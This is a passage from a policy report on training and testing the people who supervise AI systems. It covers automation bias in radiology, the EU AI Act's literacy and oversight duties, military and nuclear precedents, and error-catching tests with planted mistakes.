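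The main comparison is more reliable because the researchers chose at random who got the assistant, but it covers only one hour of learning. Participants earned a flat fee, had instructions to work as fast as possible and didn't need to know Trio afterwards. A programmer who expects to use a library for years has more reason to study it. The quiz measured knowledge of Trio, not the ability to catch an AI's mistakes, so the link to supervision is an inference, though a reasonable one. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with software agents, which leave a person even less to do.

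*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. The researchers varied the cost of a request so that some people would ask for more help than others. People's skills improved less when the help replaced their own reasoning. This result is also short-term, and logic puzzles are very different from most jobs.

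A newcomer's failure to learn is harder for an employer to notice than an expert's decline. While the AI is working, the newcomer's output looks the same whether or not they have learned, and the employer has no earlier performance to compare it with.

### Closing the gaps

Operators can learn about rare failures much sooner if they share them. Ten operators who each handle 20 cases a day will together see 1,500 cases in seven and a half days, while one operator alone would need 75 days. A shared log of failures should record the input, the output, the version of the system, what was wrong and how somebody found out. It should also include similar cases that the system got right.

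People who notice failures may need help describing what they noticed. The nurses who could recognise infections early could not at first name the signs. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital, then turned them into a course for new staff. An employer could question operators about log entries in the same way.

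A log contains only failures that somebody noticed, so the employer also has to look for the others. The employer can check a random sample of accepted outputs once the true answer is known, and send the results to the operators who accepted those outputs. Feedback that arrives months later will be more useful if it comes with the original case. A radiologist who learns that a patient had a tumour after all should see the scan again with the software's marks on it.

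Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare failures. An employer who suspects that the system fails under a particular condition can check only the cases where that condition arises. If the system fails in 40 per cent of those cases, checking six gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, because 0.6⁶ is about 0.05. Finding one at random would take about 1,500 checks. Operators' hunches about where the system is weak are therefore worth collecting, even if many turn out to be wrong. Instructors can stage failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

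Operators can keep their skills by doing some of the work without the system. Casner and colleagues recommend frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, in flight or in a simulator. The practice has to include the part the machine normally does. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the display that showed them how to steer, and the researchers think this is probably not enough to keep their instrument reading sharp. Similarly, a radiologist who hides the software's marks but reads only the scans it has selected gets no practice at deciding which scans need attention.

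The practice should also vary. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. Nobody has a well-tested figure for how often an operator of an AI system should work without it. The 1971 study suggests that four months without any practice is too long for a pilot's cognitive skills, but a radiologist or a programmer may forget faster or more slowly.

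Newcomers need unaided work to build skills rather than preserve them. An employer could have them attempt a task before they see the AI's answer, or explain the answer before they use it. This will slow them down at first, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations took only about five minutes longer than those who had the assistant write all the code.

Operators need a briefing at each update on what has changed in the cases they handle. The employer can prepare much of it by running all the cases in its log through the new version before the switch. The briefing should start with any cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and it should also include faults that have disappeared. The employer can't do this in time if the supplier replaces the model without notice, so it should ask for notice when it buys the system.

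## What law and official guidance require

Some employers will pay for briefings, failure logs and practice without the system only if they have to. Several laws and official documents now require or recommend preparation for people who operate AI. They differ on who needs it, what those people must understand and how well, how to check their understanding, and what happens to an organisation that neglects it.

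The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. The text published by the Council of the EU uses "operator" for those who make, import, sell or use AI systems in the course of business, so a hospital is an operator but the radiologist who works there is not. The Act calls the hospital a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and calls the developer that puts the system on the market a provider. This report still uses "operator" for the individual who works with the system, such as the radiologist.

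### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as a contractor. It covers nearly all AI systems used at work, including an office worker's software agent, and is not limited to particular professions.

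The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Someone who is aware of the risks can still accept a wrong answer. The definition does not mention the ability to recognise wrong answers, although "skills" could include it.

Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The measures had to suit what the staff already knew, the setting in which they used the system, and the people affected by it. The article did not define a sufficient level. An organisation that had done its best complied even if some of its staff still knew too little.

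In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the duty from organisations and have the Commission and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), recommended keeping the duty on the organisations that develop and use AI, and said that any new task for governments should add to it.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, kept the AI Act's duty on AI literacy but weakened it. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any one person.

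Suppose an office worker approves an AI-written report about a customer who does not exist. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that she knew too little for her job and that her employer could have done more to train her. Under the new wording, the employer can reply that it ran a course, without having to show what she learned. An authority could still object if the course ignored her experience or the system she used, because the amendment kept the article's requirement to take both into account.

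The preamble to the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives three reasons for the change: strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation, they burdened smaller companies in particular, and AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The preamble mentions data on the burden but gives no figures.

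The third reason is weak, since an organisation that already treats AI literacy as a priority loses little from a duty to provide it. The burden on small companies is a better reason, but it could have justified a lighter rule for them alone, and the amendment relaxed the rule for the largest employers too. The strongest argument for the change is probably that "sufficient" was so vague that a small company without lawyers could not tell whether it had complied.

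The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, must recommend common objectives. The preamble suggests drawing on two existing frameworks, one on digital skills for citizens and one on AI literacy for schools. Neither covers the supervision of a particular system. Objectives taken from general frameworks may do little for operators, because in the randomised trials of lessons about AI, only lessons about the model people were using clearly helped them catch errors.

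### People who oversee high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are products or parts of products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. An office worker's AI agent usually falls into neither group, so Article 4 may be the only rule on preparing her to use it.

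Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what data its developers used.

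For a radiologist who uses tumour-marking software, the information required by Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers how often the software errs, under which conditions, and perhaps part of the reason. The US Army's testers knew that the Patriot missile system misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Article 13 could prevent part of such a failure by requiring developers to share what they know. The hospital would still have to train radiologists to remember the instructions when they read a grainy scan.

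Article 9 also requires the provider to offer training to deployers where appropriate. To reduce the risks of use, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect a deployer to have. Much can depend on that expectation, as Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots shows. Even a provider that considers these things as required may misjudge its customers' staff and leave them with a task they cannot do.

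Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely.

Most of this is a duty to make good oversight possible. Features such as a clear display and a stop button help a trained radiologist, but they don't replace her training. Article 26(2) therefore separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This wording fits the accident record better than a rule on training alone would. The programmers who had twice as many code changes to review, for example, already knew how to review code. If "support"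 includes enough time to check, as it reasonably could, an employer like theirs would have to provide that time as well as training.

Laws rarely mention automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's reference to it. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. According to the 2010 review of automation bias, instructions did not prevent it, so a provider could satisfy the wording with a warning that does not change what people do. An authority would also struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an unsolved problem to set a clear standard for recognising automation bias or for understanding a system's limits well enough.

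For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent and trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person accepted one wrong match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept one in a hundred. The true figure is probably between one and ten in a hundred, because two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

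None of these duties applies yet. The amendment did not change Articles 13, 14 or 26, but it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product law. The EDPB and EDPS were concerned about the delay and asked the legislature to keep the original dates for some obligations.

Some systems already in use may be exempt for longer. If a private clinic starts using tumour-marking software before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the software's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A radiologist in a public hospital could therefore be legally entitled to proper preparation while one using the same software in a private clinic is not.

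### Rules for weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot crew. The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It covers both weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and weapons that need an operator to choose the target.

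The directive requires training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders how the system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are in realistic operational conditions. The armed services must review this training periodically and certify that operators have received it. Displays must also be easy for a trained operator to understand. These provisions address much of what went wrong in 2003, when crews had trained mainly on generic threats and knew little about false alarms.

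A certificate of completed training does not show that the training worked. The unit that tested new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 never reached its performance objectives, but it could have satisfied a rule that required completing courses.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general but is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train personnel who use such systems, or approve their use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias. It is sensible to train the people who approve a system's use, because the order that led a battery to fire at the F/A-18 came from battalion headquarters.

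The British Ministry of Defence published its policy JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs. Designers have to build in ways for them to do so. The policy also makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that their parts of the organisation follow the principles. This makes it easier to find out who was responsible for an ill-prepared crew, but "appropriately" is no more specific than "sufficiently" about how much people must understand.

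### Voluntary guidance and a rule that counts hours

American employers outside the military often use the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. Its item MAP 3.4 calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness, along with any relevant standards and certifications. An organisation could assess its process by checking that every operator took the course, without measuring how proficient anyone became.

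Older health rules are much more exact. Under US regulations on mammography, a doctor who reads breast X-rays needs at least 60 hours of documented education in the subject and must have read 240 examinations under supervision. To remain qualified, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Doctors also need eight hours of training in a new type of mammography before reading its images on their own.

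The regulations define a type of mammography as a technology for taking X-rays of the breast. A clinic that buys a new kind of X-ray machine therefore has to document eight hours of training for each doctor who will read its images. AI software that only marks possible tumours on the images does not seem to fit the definition, so a clinic that adds it to an existing machine would not have to document any training under this rule.

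### Levels, checks and penalties

The rules differ most in how exactly they set a level and in what happens when an organisation falls short of it.

| Rule | Level required | How anyone checks | If an organisation falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | No specific level | No set method | National penalties, or fines from the EU's AI Office in some cases |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | "Necessary" competence and training | No set method | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
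| US Directive 3000.09 | Enough for appropriate judgement about the use of force | The armed services certify the training | The department decides |
| Political Declaration | "Sufficient" understanding | No outside check | No legal penalty |
| JSP 936 | "Appropriate" understanding | The ministry's own reviews | The ministry decides |
| AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation decides | The organisation's own assessment | No legal penalty |
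| US mammography rules | Set hours and numbers of examinations | Inspectors examine clinics' records | The clinic can lose its certificate to operate |

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26(2) is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. Each member state chooses its own penalties for breaching Article 4, so an employer that neglects AI literacy may be fined in one country and only warned in another.

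The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has wider powers over companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. It can fine them for breaking any part of the Act that applies to them, including Article 4. During an inspection, its officials can ask staff for explanations and record the answers. An official could ask an operator where her system is unreliable, which would reveal more than a training attendance list. But the AI Office has this authority over a deployer only if the deployer also provides the system or belongs to the provider's corporate group, so it won't question most office workers or radiologists.

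### Whether the law should name a standard

None of the EU provisions on operators' competence specifies a degree, a number of hours or a test. Operators' jobs differ so much that any single number of hours would be wrong for most of them. Eight hours of instruction would be too much for someone who uses AI to tidy up emails and far too little for an air-defence crew. Systems also change faster than legislation. The European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledge that even the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and that the delay made compliance harder.

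No experiment has established how many hours of training would be enough. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy still did worse when some of the AI's advice was faulty. If a minimum were set without such evidence, employers might provide no more than that.

The mammography rules show that regulators can require a minimum number of cases and that clinics can work with it, but the numbers are rough. Suppose a doctor reads the minimum of 960 examinations in two years, using software that fails in a particular way once in 500 cases. The chance that she meets this failure at least once is 1 − 0.998⁹⁶⁰, or about 85 per cent, and she may not notice it. A required number of cases guarantees some practice, but it does not show that the doctor has learned the software's weaknesses.

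A flexible standard also has a drawback, because the employer judges whether its own training is adequate and has a financial incentive to decide that it is. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act leaves important normative decisions to the developers and users of AI. The vagueness can also harm operators. After an accident, an investigator can easily call any preparation inadequate, or blame the operator for failing to use it. Unless someone set a required level of training beforehand, neither the employer nor the operator can show that they met it.

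The argument for flexibility is stronger for Article 4 than for Article 26(2). Article 4 covers millions of people, many of whom use AI for tasks where a mistake does little harm, and strict requirements for all of them would waste a lot of time. Article 26(2) covers far fewer people, but their mistakes can lead to someone losing a job or being misdiagnosed. The law could require their employers to measure and record how many of the system's errors each overseer catches, without setting a fixed number of training hours for everyone.

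Official guidance could still define "necessary competence" more precisely. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on human oversight under Article 14, and the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26. If the Commission's guidelines specify what evidence of competence employers should keep, employers could begin collecting it before the duty takes effect in December 2027.

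## Which qualifications to require and how to test them

Under most of these rules, employers have to decide who is competent to supervise an AI system. They could require a university degree, expertise in the field, knowledge of AI, an apprenticeship, or a certificate for the particular system. Any requirement will exclude some people who could do the job, so an employer needs good reason to think that people who meet it catch more errors than those who don't.

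### Degrees for reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the people who run nuclear reactors, spent ten years deciding whether senior operators needed a degree. The question arose from the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and cut off most of the emergency cooling, and the reactor was damaged beyond repair. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, a presidential commission concluded that even the senior operators did not understand the plant deeply enough to handle such a confusing accident.

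The NRC first required every shift to include a technical adviser with a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent. In 1981 Commissioner Victor Gilinsky favoured requiring a bachelor's degree or equivalent for senior operators and shift supervisors, and Commissioner John Ahearne wanted degrees for ordinary reactor operators too. The aim was for one person to have both the engineering knowledge and the operating experience to analyse a complicated accident while responding to it.

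A panel of six government experts on personnel management advised against this in 1982. They thought that few good graduates would want the job, that those who took it would soon leave, and that plants would lose able operators without degrees. Their evidence from other jobs that demand vigilance under stress did not show that graduates necessarily did better. They recommended keeping an engineer on site for emergencies, mostly outside the control room. But the crew at Three Mile Island took several hours to recognise that the reactor was losing water, so an engineer who waited for a call might have arrived too late.

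In 1986 the NRC announced that it was considering a degree requirement for new senior operators, starting in 1991. Bishop, Cook, Purcell & Reynolds (1989), a law firm that represented eight electricity companies, reports that 195 of the 200 response letters opposed it. The firm also cites a 1985 study by the research organisation Battelle, which found that operators need substantial college-level knowledge but could also acquire it in specialised training programmes. In a 1988 survey, licensed operators with technical degrees were three times as likely to expect the rule to reduce safety as to improve it. Operators predicted that graduates would leave for engineering jobs without shift work.

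The letters are weak evidence about safety, because many of the objectors would have had to pay for the rule or would have lost a route to promotion. The view of operators who already had degrees is more persuasive, since the rule would have made their qualification more valuable. But it was only an opinion, mostly about who would stay in the job. Nobody had compared how operators with and without degrees handled emergencies, as the NRC's staff had admitted in 1984.

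The NRC still formally proposed two versions of the rule in December 1988. One would have required new senior operators to have a degree, and the other would have required shift supervisors to have a degree or an alternative credential. Both would also have required experience at a nuclear plant. According to a letter from the NRC in March 1989, the rule for senior operators would have exempted those who already held the job and given others four years to qualify. In August 1989 the agency withdrew the proposal and instead urged companies to help their operators earn degrees. The NRC's *Issue 134*, its record of the decision, explains that plants are safer when each shift has a team that combines academic knowledge with training on the plant and hands-on experience.

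The same reasoning applies to AI. A hospital could have one person on each shift who understands how the tumour-marking software works, rather than expecting every radiologist to understand it. As with any referral system, the weakness is that the radiologist must realise when to ask. Her medical education, which she needed for the job before the software arrived, helps her with that, but a computer science degree would not help much. An employer should therefore ask for a degree if the work itself calls for one, not just because the work now involves AI.

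### Expertise in the field of work

An operator usually needs to know the subject to judge whether an answer is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far experience in the subject protects people from an AI system's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale, and showed them a grade for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would learn to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

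| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right. The experienced radiologists did better only when the system was wrong, so a hospital that watched the groups work with a reliable system would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists. Even they, with an average of more than 15 years of experience, gave the right grade less than half the time when the system was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

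The exact figures will not apply in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Its error rate of 12 in 40 was very high, and the most experienced group had only five radiologists. As in the trial of physicians in Pakistan, part of each fall may come from losing the benefit of correct advice.

Most newer studies find that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy artery, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. For very experienced readers it stayed at 19 in 30. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern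 for ear infections. Wrong advice misled medical students the most and doctors with at least 11 years of experience the least. The experienced doctors were also less likely than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, so they weren't just more reluctant to change their minds.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, an article on a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, reports a smaller advantage from experience. Six radiologists read breast X-rays with AI grades, some of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When they saw the AI's grade before making their own decision, the two least experienced followed the wrong grade in 41.7 per cent of these cases and the two most experienced in 30.0 per cent, a difference of seven decisions in 60. When the display also showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the rate for the least experienced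 fell to 20.0 per cent. A better display may therefore help a beginner as much as years of practice, though the radiologists always used this display last, after seeing the images twice.

Experience seems to offer less protection when the AI misses something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI and then the same cases with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the median reader found 71 per cent of the cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. When the AI marked healthy tissue, the readers did somewhat better than without it. The study had no group that read the cases twice without AI, and it used unusually difficult images, but a fall of 32 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

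These results support requiring expertise in the field. They also fit the experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which lessons on a model helped only people who were good at the task. But years on the job are a rough measure of expertise, particularly if AI has been doing the difficult part of the work. An employer can measure expertise more directly by asking a candidate to handle some cases without the system.

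### Knowledge of AI

An employer that wants operators to know about AI needs a way to measure what they know. Lintner's 2024 review of AI literacy scales covered 16 scales and 22 studies of their validity, according to a later review, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026). Thirteen of the scales asked people to rate their own ability, and only three used questions or tasks with right and wrong answers. The think tank Interface adds, in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), that the validated scales were for students and the general public. Researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity, and none across cultures.

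Self-ratings are a poor basis for choosing operators. The subtitle of *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "misalignment" between self-reported and objective measures. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own abilities did not predict how well they controlled their use of a language model or how well they did on the task. A workshop improved their use of the model but barely changed their ratings, so an evaluation based on self-ratings would have mostly missed the improvement. Job applicants have even more reason than students to rate themselves highly.

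Researchers have since written more tests with right answers. *GLAT* (2024), for example, has 20 questions on generative AI. A score on such a test is better evidence of knowledge than a self-rating, but it does not show how many errors someone catches. *Beyond AI Literacy* similarly treats deciding when to rely on AI as something that older frameworks did not need to test.

For most operators, a few questions about their own system would be more useful than a general test. The office worker could be asked which parts of an 80-page contract she would read herself, and why. If she answers that the agent reads only the beginning of a long document, she knows enough about that limit. The person who investigates errors for the whole office may need more general knowledge, so a test like *GLAT* could be a reasonable first screen for that job.

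### Time as an apprentice

Some professions require years of training before people may work alone. Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took in 2006 to qualify for four jobs that involve watching aircraft or missiles on a display.

| Job | Time to qualify | How people spent it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of courses on Patriot, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
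| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses and simulator practice, with periods of service in a unit between them |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

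The comparison suggests that US crews had too little time to prepare. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours of deliberate practice, or two years of full-time instruction. The Israeli officers and the controllers had spent more than two years preparing, though not all of it practicing, while the US crews had spent far less. US crews had also recently shot down two friendly aircraft.

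The comparison does not prove that longer training is better, because the organisations differed in many other ways. The Israeli army chose its officers from the best sergeants, and the controllers had to pass aptitude tests before they started. The controllers' academy had about two instructors per student. The Israeli course dealt only with fighting the air battle, while US enlisted soldiers spent much of their course learning to maintain equipment. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for any of these groups, and say they do not claim that either of the other organisations has found the right length.

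The controllers also took 28 to 40 months partly because of the standard they had to meet. A controller could work alone only after performing well enough and satisfying a mentor, and this took longer in busier airspace. Israeli operators likewise moved up from their first post once they were good enough, which took four months to a year. An employer who copied only the number of months would pass slow learners before they were ready and make fast learners wait unnecessarily.

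Some time in the workplace is still useful. The US aviation authority noticed that trainees who had observed work there before their formal training learned faster and failed less often. They may have picked up things that no course covers, such as which colleagues to ask about an odd case. But the authority did not assign people to observe at random, so those who did may also have already been more committed to the job.

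A long apprenticeship has a further drawback for AI operators. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, an apprentice will see eight versions in two years, and much of what she learns about the first will be out of date by the end. Her knowledge of contracts or X-rays will last, so an apprenticeship is mainly a way to gain expertise in the subject, and an employer should test knowledge of the AI system separately.

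### Three tiers and a warning about certificates

A certificate for a particular system would address this, but not everyone who uses AI needs one. Interface proposes three levels of preparation, based on what people do with AI and how serious the consequences are rather than on their seniority or technical background. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| People | What they should be able to do | What the employer should record |
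|---|---|---|
| All relevant staff and contractors | Know which AI systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong, and whom to tell | Awareness training |
| People whose job requires them to use AI | Know the limits of their system, verify its output, and recognise when to pass a case on | Training on that system, and written reasons for choosing it |
| People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | Notice malfunctions, bias and gradual changes in performance, and know when to override the system | An assessment of competence, reviewed every year or whenever the system changes |

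The levels are a sensible way to save money, because they limit formal assessment to the people whose mistakes matter most. However, Interface borrows the AI Act's definition of high risk, which doesn't measure how hard a system is to supervise. An office worker whose agent can email customers and change their accounts would usually be at the middle level, and her employer would need only to record her training. If a mistake could be expensive or hard to reverse, the employer should test her as well.

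Interface advises against introducing a certificate of AI literacy yet. It wants researchers to validate a way of measuring AI literacy first, because otherwise a certificate could become a formality and encourage untested courses. The UK, by contrast, already awards a government-backed digital badge to people who complete the short courses on its free AI Skills Hub. The badge is meant to signal their competence to any employer.

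The warning is convincing for a general certificate that people can take between jobs. Lintner's review found few tests that could support such a certificate, and an employer would have to guess how a score relates to the errors a person catches. The warning applies much less to a certificate for one job and one system, because the employer can directly observe how well the person does that job. Air traffic controllers' qualifications already work roughly this way. A controller who moves to another centre has to repeat the on-the-job training there, though experienced controllers may finish faster.

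### A test with planted errors

An employer can test whether an operator catches errors by the same method as a trial of a course. The employer gives her a mix of right and wrong outputs and counts both the errors she catches and the correct outputs she rejects. The wrong outputs should be real mistakes saved from the system's past work. They should include omissions, because the readers in the British study did worse with AI than without it when it missed a cancer. Some should be of kinds her course did not cover. She should work with her usual tools, time limits and interruptions.

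Suppose the test contains 20 planted errors and the pass mark is 17. If an operator catches a share p of errors in the long run, and each catch is independent of the others, her chance of catching exactly k of the 20 is

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 20. Her chance of passing is the sum for k = 17, 18, 19 and 20. For someone who catches 90 per cent of errors, this is 0.190 + 0.285 + 0.270 + 0.122, or about 87 per cent.

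| Share of errors caught in the long run | Chance of passing with 17 of 20 | Chance of passing with 34 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 80% | 41% | 29% |
| 70% | 11% | 2% |

With 20 errors, the test distinguishes fairly well between operators who catch 90 per cent and those who catch 70 per cent. It is much less reliable for operators who catch 80 per cent, who will pass two times in five. Doubling the number of errors makes a weak operator less likely to pass by luck but does little to improve a strong operator's chance of passing.

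Catches are not really independent, because an operator who doesn't know about a weakness in the AI system may miss every error that comes from it. She could miss all three errors on contracts with a changed date, catch the other 17 and pass. After Three Mile Island, the NRC raised the pass mark for its written examination to 80 per cent overall, with at least 70 per cent in each section. An employer could similarly set a minimum for each important kind of error.

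Mixing the 20 errors with only 20 correct outputs would make the test quickest, but the operator would soon notice that half the outputs were wrong and search harder than she does at work. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search images, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cases of disease as the disease becomes rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when a higher share of images show cancer. If people respond to rare AI errors in the same way, a test full of errors will make operators look better at finding them than they are at work.

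A realistic test is therefore long. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a test with 20 errors needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 cases. The 380 correct outputs at least give a precise measure of wrong rejections. If the employer allows up to 28 wrong rejections, someone who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs in the long run will stay within the limit about 98 per cent of the time, while someone who rejects 10 per cent will do so only about 5 per cent of the time.

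How long a 400-case test takes depends on the work. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the British readers took about 25 to 34 seconds per case, so 400 cases would take three to four hours. An office worker who needs ten minutes per contract would take about 67 hours. For a system that is wrong once in 200 cases, the test would need 4,000 cases, which is impractical even for a radiologist.

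Alternatively, the employer can plant the errors in ordinary work. If the operator handles 20 cases a day, 20 errors spread over 2,000 cases would take about five months and raise the error rate by only one percentage point. She should know that her employer does this, but not when. If she accepts a planted error, a second person has to stop it before it reaches a patient or customer. This method also measures how she works when nobody seems to be watching. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after discovering that its operators routinely slept on duty, which no examination would have revealed.

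When an operator misses an error, the employer can give her the same case again some weeks later, without the AI's answer. If she gets it right alone, she probably relied too much on the system. If she gets it wrong, she needs to learn more about the subject. Either way, the employer should not reuse the case in a later test, because operators could pass by memorising last year's planted errors without understanding the subject. In 1975 Forrest Remick, a former reactor operator and examiner, complained of a similar problem in reactor operators' training, which he said aimed at passing examinations instead of understanding reactors.

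### Retesting, suspension and cost

An operator's certificate should lapse when the system changes enough to make different mistakes. A full test after every update would be expensive, since four updates a year would require 1,600 test cases. If the employer's briefing on an update covers new mistakes, operators can take a short test on those mistakes, and take the full test once a year.

Operators may also need retesting because the system has become more reliable. Until 1973, US reactor operators could renew their licences by showing that they had worked safely. But newer plants ran for longer without a shutdown, which left operators with less practice at starting and stopping them, so regulators began requiring a refresher programme or another examination. Similarly, an AI system that seldom fails gives its operators little practice at catching failures.

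The NRC also found that strict retesting has drawbacks. From 1987, every operator had to pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence. The examinations strained the agency's staff, and operators found them extremely stressful. One shift supervisor said the week of examinations was worse than a year in Vietnam. By 1992 the NRC's staff had concluded that many failures came from weaknesses in the companies' training programmes, and in 1994 the agency decided to oversee those programmes instead of examining every operator. Similarly, if several operators of an AI system miss the same kind of error, their employer should look at the course and the display before blaming them.

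Someone who fails should not keep supervising the system alone. Hawley and colleagues report that Israeli Patriot operators had to pass regular practical examinations and automatically lost the right to serve on alert if they failed. This rule keeps weak operators away from dangerous work, but it will also remove some good ones. An operator who catches 90 per cent of errors fails the 20-error test 13 per cent of the time. If she takes it once a year for five years, her chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.867⁵, or about 51 per cent.

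Suspension should therefore be brief and should not count as a punishment. The operator could keep working while a colleague reviews her decisions, then take a new test after more practice. Even if her skill did not change, a second attempt would raise her chance of passing to about 98 per cent. It would also raise the chance of passing for someone who catches 70 per cent of errors from 11 to about 20 per cent, so the employer should limit the number of attempts. If even the most experienced operators fail, the employer should stop using the system for that work or change the job.

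A small clinic may have only two radiologists and nobody to prepare 400 cases with known answers. Clinics that use the same software could share the work through a professional association. US nuclear companies did something similar in the 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that accredited their training programmes. A shared test might contain no scans from one clinic's older machine, but that clinic could add a few of its own. The software's supplier could also provide a test, though the supplier would have an interest in making its customers' staff look competent.

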